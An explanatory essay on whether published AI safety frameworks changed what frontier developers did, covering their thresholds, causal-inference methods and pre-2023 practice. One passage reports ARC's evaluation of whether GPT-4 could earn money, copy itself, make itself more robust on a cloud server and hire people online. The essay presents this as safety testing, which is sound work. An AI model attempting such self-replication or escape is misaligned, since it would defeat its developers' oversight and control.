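# Did Safety Frameworks Change What Frontier AI Developers Did?

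## What is a safety framework, and what would it mean for one to change behavior?

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI sets out how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what protections it will put in place if it finds them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework. These policies deal with severe harms, most commonly help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that automate AI research and so bring on every other danger sooner. The early adopters wrote their frameworks voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union have since included similar documents in their rules for the largest developers.

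It is easy to show that the frameworks exist, harder to show that developers follow them, and harder still to show that developers would have behaved differently without them. A company can follow its framework because the framework describes what it already planned to do.

### From test to release

The idea of a safety framework came from METR, a non-profit that works on AI safety. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sorts the contents of twelve frameworks into nine parts. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Nine define capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards, and nine say when or how often the developer will test. Only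 seven commit the developer to testing hard enough to draw out everything the model can do. The parts that could cost a developer most are the conditions for holding back a deployment, which three frameworks lack, and the conditions for halting development, which four lack.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was in force from May 2025 to February 2026, and its rule for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons shows how the parts of a framework fit together. Anthropic first checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it examined in full. A model counts as notably more capable if it has had either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines raw computing power with better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A model that meets neither condition needs no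 further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decides otherwise. If a model meets either one, Anthropic runs a comprehensive assessment and compares the model with a threshold called CBRN-3. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

Anthropic then has to show that the model is far enough below the threshold. If it cannot, it applies the stricter regime as though the model had crossed, even without evidence that the model is dangerous.

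The stricter regime is AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It requires Anthropic to deploy the model with safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and to protect the weights well against thieves who do not work for a state. The company assesses whether its measures meet both standards, and in parallel it tests the model again to confirm that the next level, ASL-4, is unnecessary. If both checks succeed, it may release the model. If it cannot put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, it must promptly reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime.

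In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and four colleagues at SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, often because they don't attach measurable conditions to words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

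Other developers build the same chain differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities, each at two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests, it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyber. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relies more on numerical thresholds. According to METR, it will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on a biology and chemistry benchmark.

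### Twelve adopters

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA then published theirs. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025 and the same number in December 2025.

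That leaves eight of the twenty signatories. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Nine of the twelve frameworks came out after Seoul. It is therefore unclear whether asking what those developers would have done "without a framework" means removing only the document or also the public promise that came before it. The documents have also changed. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its RSP by July 2026, including a far-reaching revision in version 3.0. OpenAI replaced its beta text in April 2025 and, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), began rewriting its framework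 again in August 2026. Claims about the effect of "the RSP" or "the Preparedness Framework" therefore need to specify a version.

### Compared with what?

The counterfactual effect of a framework is the difference between what a developer did with it and what the developer would have done without it. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done, and it is hard to estimate from a dozen companies. The definition is also ambiguous, because "without it" can describe at least four different worlds. People who argue about whether frameworks work often compare the real world with different alternatives.

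For example, Anthropic built classifiers for ASL-3, which are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, and block material that could help someone make a weapon. In its announcement of RSP version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers in order to comply with the ASL-3 deployment standard. This claim compares what Anthropic did with what it would have done without its own framework, all else being equal. It is also a company's account of its own policy, so it deserves some caution.

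Comparing today's industry with one in which no developer had ever published a framework would also capture the effects of frameworks on other companies. Anthropic claims that its RSP encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies, and notes that some companies have since deployed classifiers like its own. If so, the RSP's effect on the industry is larger than its effect on Anthropic alone. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company may therefore be more willing to accept the burden of a safeguard if its rivals have frameworks too. But Stelling and colleagues point out that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let their standards fall together.

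A third alternative is that Anthropic had the same framework with weaker wording, which required ASL-3 only once tests proved that a model had crossed the threshold. By Anthropic's own account, its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the evidence does not establish that the risk is high. A laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive. With evidence this uncertain, the actual wording leads to ASL-3 and the weaker wording would not. The clause about the burden of proof would then explain much more of Anthropic's behavior than the existence of a framework would.

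The last alternative is a world with regulation instead of frameworks. This comparison is difficult because the actual laws grew partly out of the frameworks, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, including thresholds that the developer itself defines. If no company had written a framework first, legislators would have needed another model, and they might have produced a stricter law, a later one or none. Voluntary and legal documents now exist side by side. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them.

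The answers can differ widely, as this example with invented numbers shows. Developers A and B have frameworks, and developer C does not. The table gives the month in which each installs a weapons classifier, counted from the month when A installs one in the actual world.

| World | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks as they are | 0 | 3 | never |
| A has no framework; B keeps its own | 3 | 5 | never |
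| A has a framework with weaker wording | 2 | 4 | never |
| No developer has a framework | 12 | 15 | never |
| A law and no frameworks | 18 | 18 | 18 |

On these figures, a critic can correctly say that A's framework hardly mattered, because it brought A's classifier forward by three months, and an advocate can correctly say that frameworks together brought it forward by a year. Compared with the law, frameworks protected the users of A and B much sooner but left C without a classifier. If an attacker would choose C's model, the law is the better option despite its delay.

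### Keeping a rule and being changed by it

Most outside scrutiny of frameworks is about compliance, or whether the developer did what it said it would. That is worth knowing, but compliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a framework to change what a developer does.

A developer can comply fully with a rule that changes nothing. METR quotes xAI's criterion for honesty, which allows a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models stick to what they know under pressure. If a model already met that criterion when first tested, xAI could comply without changing anything. A rule can also change what a developer does even if the developer breaks it. Suppose a developer that would otherwise test once a year promises a full assessment after every six months of improvements. If it carries one out three weeks late, it has broken the rule, but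 the rule still brought the test forward by more than five months.

A developer may also be cautious for reasons other than its framework. In version 3.1 of the RSP, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. Such a pause would be evidence of Anthropic's caution, but only weak evidence that the RSP influenced its behavior.

The quality of the text is a separate matter. In the SaferAI study, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would reach 54%. These scores measure what developers have written down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not match practice. They also found vague wording, such as "may consider", which makes it hard to predict what a company will decide or to tell afterwards whether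 it kept its word. They suggest that current frameworks may be more useful for helping companies manage risk internally than for helping outsiders hold them to account. If they are right, a framework could have a real effect inside a company but leave little evidence for outsiders to find.

A framework might change when a developer builds a safeguard, how good the safeguard is, or whether the developer releases the model at all, and evidence of one effect is not evidence of the others. Anthropic's account of what it hoped for is mostly about timing. It wanted the RSP to act as an "internal forcing function" that sped up work on safeguards by making them a condition of launch. Its statement about increasingly accurate classifiers is about quality. Neither shows that Anthropic ever withheld a model it would otherwise have released.

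A safety framework could speed up a release instead of delaying it. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic proceeds to deployment once it has met the ASL-3 standards and finished its follow-up test. Such a rule holds a model back until the conditions are met, but it also settles in advance what counts as enough, so it could cut short an internal argument that might otherwise have gone on for months. It is not obvious which effect is stronger.

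### An uncertain record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, judges the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain. It reports that in 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards as a precaution, after tests triggered early warnings or could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. The frameworks prescribe this kind of response, but that does not establish that they caused it.

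Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Outsiders have checked compliance only to a limited extent, because most frameworks are recent, developers disclose little about how they apply them, and no standardised external audits exist. The frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power, and they do not fully match international risk management standards. Their practical impact also depends on how thoroughly each company carries out its commitments. Bengio and colleagues expect adherence to differ between companies and between areas of risk, and they cite a study of earlier voluntary pledges by AI companies, which found that fulfilment varied from one measure to the next.

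Better audits would remove some of this uncertainty. An auditor with full access could establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether its safeguards met its own standard. But even if the developer had complied perfectly, the auditor still wouldn't know what it would have done if it had promised nothing.

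## How can an effect be inferred from a dozen companies?

Statisticians describe the missing comparison with what they call potential outcomes. Let Y_i(1) be the outcome for developer i if it has a safety framework, and Y_i(0) the outcome for the same developer at the same time if it has none. The outcome might be the weeks it spends testing a model, or a score for the strength of its safeguards. The effect of the framework on developer i is then

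Y_i(1) − Y_i(0).

Anthropic has a framework, so researchers could in principle measure its Y(1) but not its Y(0). Mistral AI promised a framework at Seoul but had not published one, so researchers could in principle measure only its Y(0). Any estimate of the effect has to fill in the missing value using other evidence, such as data on other developers, data on the same developer at an earlier date, or documents that show why the developer acted.

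The outcome also has to measure what developers did. SaferAI's scores for published frameworks cannot serve as the outcome, because a developer without a framework has no document to score.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

If developers that adopted frameworks averaged 70 out of 100 on a score of safety practices, and those that didn't averaged 50, part of the 20-point gap might be the effect of the frameworks. The rest would have existed anyway.

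Selection is one reason a gap would have existed even without frameworks. People who worry about catastrophic risk are more likely to write a framework, and they would probably test for dangerous capabilities without one. If the adopters would have scored 65 without frameworks, the frameworks' effect is 5 points and selection accounts for the other 15 points of the gap.

A confounder is anything that influences both adoption and conduct. For example, customers such as banks and governments may require a developer to have both a published policy and good safeguards. Confounders can also change over time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the example of Executive Order 14179, which revoked US federal AI safety requirements in January 2025 and reduced the outside pressure on laboratories. If a developer published its framework that winter and its safeguards then got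 worse because of the order, a before-and-after comparison would make the framework look responsible.

Anticipation makes it hard to choose the date from which to measure a framework's effect. Some of the companies that promised frameworks at Seoul in May 2024 published nothing until months later. If one of them started building a classifier that summer, it would already look careful before its framework was published. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud, 2025) points out that the usual assumption of "no anticipation" is trivial when taken literally, because a future policy cannot affect the past. Researchers need to assume instead that nobody changes their behavior on learning that the policy is coming. For the Seoul signatories, it may therefore be better to measure the effect from the date of the promise.

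Finally, one developer's framework can change what another developer does, which is called spillover. The notation Y_i(1) is valid only if developer i's outcome depends on no framework but its own. That assumption fails if Anthropic's RSP influenced its rivals, as the company claims. Spillover can also be harmful, because a developer that weakens its standards gives its competitors a commercial reason to do the same.

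With spillover, each developer has more than one effect to estimate. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) distinguishes the "switching effect" of changing one unit's treatment while all others stay the same from the "total effect" of the whole program. In the earlier table of invented installation dates, the switching effect of A's framework is three months and the total effect is twelve.

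### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences is the standard way to use a comparison group when nobody assigned the treatment at random. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, survey the method and its problems. It works like this, with invented scores:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 40 | 70 | 30 |
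| Non-adopters | 30 | 50 | 20 |

The non-adopters improved by 20 points without frameworks. If the adopters would also have improved by 20, they would have gone from 40 to 60. They actually reached 70, so the estimated effect is 10 points:

(70 − 40) − (50 − 30) = 10.

The subtraction corrects for the simplest kind of selection by removing any advantage that stays constant, such as a more careful culture. It therefore does not matter that the adopters started 10 points ahead.

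The estimate does not account for spillover. Suppose the non-adopters gained 5 of their 20 points by copying safeguards that adopters had built for their frameworks. Without any frameworks, the non-adopters would have improved by only 15 points and, by the same reasoning, so would the adopters. The adopters would then have reached 55, so the true effect on them is 15. The estimate of 10 is too low because it counts the frameworks' influence on other companies as progress that would have happened anyway.

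Butts shows that this holds generally: spillover onto the comparison group biases the estimate in the direction opposite to the spillover. If non-adopters had instead lost 5 points by cutting corners to win customers from more cautious rivals, they would have improved by 25 points without that loss, and the true effect on adopters would be only 5.

His remedy is to find comparison units that are too far from the treated ones, geographically or economically, for the effects to reach them. He discusses two studies of Empowerment Zones, a US program that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighborhoods. Busso and colleagues compared the zones with areas, mostly far away, that had applied and been turned down, and found a significant fall in poverty. Neumark and Kolko compared the zones with areas within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect. The results could differ because benefits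 spread to the nearby areas.

This remedy seems hard to apply to AI. The companies most similar to OpenAI are its closest rivals, which read its policies and hire its staff. A company remote enough to have escaped OpenAI's influence is probably too different to be a good comparison.

### Would the trends have been parallel?

The estimate of 10 depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that Y(0), the outcome without a framework, would have changed by the same average amount for adopters and non-adopters. The two groups may start at different levels, but whatever made some companies adopt a framework must not also have made them improve faster.

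I'd be surprised if that were true here.

The adopters include the companies with the most capable models, and a developer whose model can help someone make a weapon has more reason to build safeguards than the developer of a weaker model. Most adopters are American, while the six Seoul signatories with no published framework include three Chinese companies, one French and one Emirati. Changes in law, customers and political pressure will therefore have affected the two groups differently.

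The estimated effect also depends on whether "parallel" growth means the same number of points or the same proportion. The non-adopters' score grew by two thirds, from 30 to 50. If the adopters' score would have grown by the same proportion without frameworks, it would have reached about 67, and the estimated effect shrinks from 10 points to about 3. A safety score has no natural unit that would settle which assumption is right.

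Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the treatment began, but Roth and colleagues warn against relying on this check. They repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang. Boys and girls grow at similar rates until about age 13 and then diverge, but this does not show that bar mitzvahs, which take place at 13, make boys taller. With little data, the check can also easily miss a real difference in trends.

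*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains that if the check does find a difference, it may reflect anticipation, trends that were never parallel, or both. When adopters were already improving faster, the estimate is too high if they were on a steeper path anyway, but too low if they were preparing for their own frameworks.

Roth and colleagues recommend reporting how badly the assumption would have to fail before the result disappeared. For example, if the trends had differed by at most 5 points before adoption, they would have to differ by twice that much afterwards to explain away an effect of 10 points, ignoring chance.

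Developers also adopted frameworks at different times, so a standard regression partly compares late adopters with early adopters, whose frameworks may still be improving their safeguards. It then subtracts that improvement as though it would have happened without the frameworks. Roth and colleagues call these comparisons "forbidden" and note that they can give the estimate the wrong sign. Researchers can avoid them by comparing adopters only with developers that have not yet adopted a framework, but that leaves even fewer companies.

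"Having a framework" also means different things in different years. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

### Six companies, twenty arrangements

Even if all these assumptions held, the result could still be luck. For example, three adopters' scores might improve by 35, 30 and 25 points, and three non-adopters' scores by 24, 20 and 16. The averages are 30 and 20, as before, and every adopter improved more than every non-adopter.

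A permutation test calculates how often shuffling the labels would produce a gap this large if frameworks made no difference to any company. There are 20 ways to choose three "adopters" from six companies. The p-value is the share of those 20 arrangements with a gap at least as large as the real one. Only the real arrangement has a gap of 10, so p = 1/20 = 0.05.

With these six companies, a one-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, the conventional cutoff, whatever the data. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, cannot give one below 0.10.

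Zhu's study shows how little can be inferred from a small sample. Developers described their changes in prose in three of the revisions and listed them in five. By Zhu's stricter measure, readers of the prose accounts could not identify 70% of the material changes, compared with 61% for readers of the lists. There are only 56 ways to assign the "prose" and "list" labels to eight revisions, and the test gave p = 0.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

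More companies would help. Four adopters and four non-adopters give 70 arrangements, and the twelve adopters and six Seoul signatories with nothing published give 18,564. Differences in timing help too. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) shuffles the labels "early", "late" and "untreated" together. With two early adopters, one late adopter and three non-adopters, this would give 60 arrangements instead of 20.

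But AI developers decided for themselves whether to adopt a framework, so adoption was not random, however many arrangements are possible. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, cautions that the shuffled results are a poor benchmark when treated groups differ systematically from the rest. Roth and colleagues still consider the test useful, because if chance cannot be ruled out even on the generous assumption that adoption was random, the data are not strong evidence of an effect.

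Some tests work with very few groups. Hagemann (2018), in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, reports that one such test performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups. Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters*, offers a test for groups that vary by different amounts, which needs at least four treated groups and a similar number of controls. However, both tests are for groups with many observations each, and a developer that releases a handful of major models a year provides few.

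### Looking for evidence inside one decision

With so few companies, a close study of one decision may be more informative than another comparison between companies. Process tracing looks for evidence that we would expect under one explanation but not under its rivals. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts this evidence into four kinds of test, two of which matter most here.

An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does little to confirm it. If a framework caused a developer to build a classifier, the developer must have known about the framework's requirement before it committed to the project. Records showing that engineers had finished the classifier before anyone drafted the framework would all but rule out this explanation. If the framework came first, the explanation would remain possible, but so would many others.

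In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence strongly supports an explanation, but not finding it weakens the explanation only slightly. An example would be a dated internal memo in which managers delay a profitable launch because the model does not yet meet the framework's standard. Few rival explanations would account for such a memo, but a framework could easily change what a company does without anyone writing one.

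Collier's other tests are the straw in the wind, which is weak evidence either way, and the doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. He adds that researchers should not apply the categories rigidly. In *Process Tracing with Bayes*, Bennett (2014) withdraws his earlier description of hoop tests as "necessary" and smoking guns as "sufficient". Evidence can be inaccurate or missing, and someone may later think of a better explanation, so no test should make a researcher completely certain.

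### How far should the evidence move us?

Bennett instead treats the strength of a test as a matter of probability, using Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. All the probabilities in the following example are invented. A researcher starts 50% confident that a framework mattered to a developer's decision (odds of 1 to 1) and considers each piece of evidence separately.

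| Evidence | Probability if the framework mattered | Probability if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard shipped on time | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% | 25% |
| A dated memo shows a costly delay made to meet the framework | 0.3 | 0.03 | 91% | 42% |

The safeguard had a 0.9 probability if the framework mattered, but 0.7 if it didn't, because competent companies usually ship safeguards on time anyway. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.3, which raises belief that the framework mattered from 50% to only 56%. The memo is much less likely to exist, even if the framework mattered. But it is ten times as likely to exist if the framework mattered as if it didn't, so the memo alone raises belief from 50% to 91%.

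Treating each piece of weak evidence as independent would overstate the case for an effect. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for ten safeguards shipped on time would raise belief in an effect from 50% to over 92%, even though a well-run engineering department could explain all ten. Bennett notes that evidence wholly determined by other evidence adds nothing, so a news story based on the memo should not count a second time.

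The memo's 91% also depends on what "the framework did not matter" means. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, argue that researchers should name the rival explanations, because a hypothesis can be false in countless ways. Suppose managers wanted the delay for commercial reasons and cited the framework as an excuse. The memo would then be fairly likely, with a probability of, say, 0.15. Suppose also that there is a third explanation, under which the memo has a probability of 0.03, and that all three explanations start out equally probable. Finding the memo then raises the probability of the framework explanation from 33% to only 63%.

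More than one explanation can also be true at once. A developer might delay a launch partly because of its framework and partly to protect its reputation. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating each such mixture as a separate hypothesis, such as "mostly the framework" or "both about equally", though the exact boundaries between them are hard to define.

Fairfield and Charman concede that the numbers are partly arbitrary, and suggest that researchers can report likelihood ratios and let readers choose their own starting probabilities. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett, 2021) defends the approach against doubts about whether it is worth the effort. Here, the approach is probably most useful for showing where people disagree. Two people who read the same memo may differ about how often managers use frameworks as excuses, which is easier to investigate than whether frameworks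 "work".

By the same calculation, outsiders can learn little from finding no memo. Suppose companies would make only one in ten such memos public, whether or not the framework mattered. A public memo would still raise belief that the framework mattered from 50% to 91%, because the likelihood ratio would still be ten. But an outsider who searched and found no memo should lower that belief only from 50% to 49%.

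## What did developers do before the first scaling policies of 2023, and what changed after?

Any estimate of the frameworks' effect has to account for what developers were already doing before Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023. If a developer was testing its models for dangerous abilities in 2022, a policy it published in 2023 can't be the reason it started, though it could be the reason it continued or tested harder. OpenAI left the fullest public record of its practices before the RSP, beginning in February 2019.

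### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full model. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model after nine months.

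No written rule required this. OpenAI cited its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, but the Charter only predicted that safety and security concerns would lead the company to publish less. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI had no fixed test for moving from one size to the next either. Before releasing the second model, it considered how easily people could use it to produce coherent text, how soon others would build something similar, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and what experts advised. *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes two findings that OpenAI had from outside partners before it released the last and full-size model. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 of the model already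 available. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Only the first finding favored release. OpenAI released the model, having seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. With a capability threshold, it would have had to decide in advance which kind of finding mattered more.

By then other developers had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 protected the public less than it had in February. OpenAI still kept to its plan, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. This suggests that a developer may stick to a public plan that nobody enforces, even after the original reason for it has weakened.

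Other developers were also cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists two that held back large models that year, the AI company Hugging Face and the researchers who built GROVER, a similar text generator. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full GPT-2, some of which also chose a staged release. Caution could apparently spread from one developer to others without a safety framework, although some of these groups might have been cautious anyway.

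### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, its next model. From June 2020 it offered access through an application programming interface (API). Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's output, and OpenAI could cut off their access. OpenAI (2020) said it chose an API because selling access would help pay for its research, most companies could not run such a large model themselves, and an API would make it easier to respond to misuse.

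Since the safer choice was also the profitable one, GPT-3 is weak evidence of restraint.

OpenAI had rules for customers who built applications on GPT-3, but no comparable rule about when it could release a model of its own. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to prevent misuse. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, and AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) notes that it continued to restrict harmful uses and the countries it served after the list ended.

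OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. One of its safeguards, a limit on the length of the model's output, had little effect on violations. The company had also built classifiers to detect content such as hate speech and material about self-harm.

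OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. This is a small piece of evidence, from before any framework existed, that a written policy can change what a developer does. However, it concerns how quickly OpenAI responded to misuse by its customers, not whether it launched a model.

### Testing GPT-4 for weapons and self-replication

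OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it ran tests that resemble those that frameworks later required. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, more than 50 outside experts examined the model, including specialists in chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. Much of this work was red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find flaws.

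The testers put a set of questions about weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. The testers thought it would be most useful to people without scientific training. However, its answers were often too vague to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. The cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at writing code to exploit them.

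The most unusual test came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether the system could earn money, copy itself and make itself more robust while running on a cloud service with a little money and a language model API account. One task was to hire people online for small jobs. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves, but it could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the final version.

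These tests had no agreed consequences. ARC also tested Anthropic's Claude, and METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) gave some information about both models. But *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that neither test was an audit. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to publish its findings independently, and there was no formal expectation that they would influence deployment. If GPT-4 had managed to copy itself, OpenAI might well have delayed the launch, but no published rule required it to.

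OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, partly because it worried that the release would intensify competition between developers. It hired forecasters to study that risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it. OpenAI launched without the extra delay. It had no rule about how much of this risk was acceptable, so outsiders cannot check the decision against one.

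### Chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Its decisions to withhold and then deploy Claude therefore depended on what competitors had released, not on a finding that Claude was dangerous or that its safeguards were ready.

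Anthropic doesn't mention any written rule that required it to wait, and an unwritten policy can lapse unannounced. A critic in *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders had given investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier. The critic says Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. This is one person's interpretation of private impressions. A framework makes such disputes easier to settle because outsiders can compare its versions.

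In March 2023, six months before the RSP, Anthropic also said in *Core views on AI safety* that it intended to make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organization evaluate its models. Anthropic therefore had the central idea of the RSP before it wrote the policy. This makes it harder to say what Anthropic would have done without the RSP, because the same people with the same intentions would still have been running the company.

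Google's delay in releasing a chatbot is harder to interpret. It presented LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but did not open its chatbot Bard to the public until March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Google's 2018 AI Principles committed it in general terms to build and test AI for safety but set no capability threshold for release. The delay may have reflected concern about harm, but Google also had commercial reasons to avoid a chatbot that made things up, because it sells advertising alongside search results.

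### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments negotiated by the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, several of which address the same topics as the RSP published two months later.

The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models. Testers would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies would restrict access to unreleased weights to employees who needed it, and run a program to detect insider threats. They would also publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations and limitations.

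At least some of the safeguards that tech firms agreed to with the White House in 2023 were existing practice. The law firm WilmerHale observed in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already carried out red-teaming. OpenAI had arranged tests covering weapons, hacking and self-replication before it released GPT-4 in March 2023.

The commitments contained no capability thresholds and did not specify what a company must do if a test found a dangerous ability. A company could find that its model helped people make weapons, publish a report about it, and release the model without breaking any explicit rule. The commitments also did not identify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as the Associated Press pointed out in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023).

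The scope was also narrow at first. The July 2023 promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any yet released, so a model that only matched GPT-4 was exempt. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the new wording covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Apple joined in July 2024.

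The timing makes the frameworks' effect hard to measure. OpenAI made its 2023 promises to the White House five months before it published its Preparedness Framework, and Google made the same promises ten months before Google DeepMind published its own framework. If the companies' testing improved during 2024, the promises, the frameworks or both could be the reason. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such commitments report publicly on what they did, in part to show whether the commitments changed their behavior, but the White House did not ask for such reports.

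### Practice by practice

The table compares the public record before September 2023 with practice since. The framework counts come from METR and cover the twelve in force in December 2025.

| Practice | Before September 2023 | Since then | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Weapons, hacking and self-replication tests on GPT-4 | Nine of twelve frameworks set out when or how often to test | Existed, then grew |
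| Outside testing | More than 50 experts and ARC on GPT-4 | METR also publishes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Existed, then grew |
| Misuse filters | Review of GPT-3 applications; classifiers to monitor GPT-4 | Anthropic's weapons classifiers under ASL-3 | Existed, then grew |
| Weight security | White House promise, with few public details | Eleven of twelve frameworks cover it | Promise existed; change in practice unclear |
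| Published safety reports | Model card for GPT-2, system card for GPT-4 | System cards and separate risk reports | Existed, then grew |
| Named responsible officer | Safety and policy teams | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently new |
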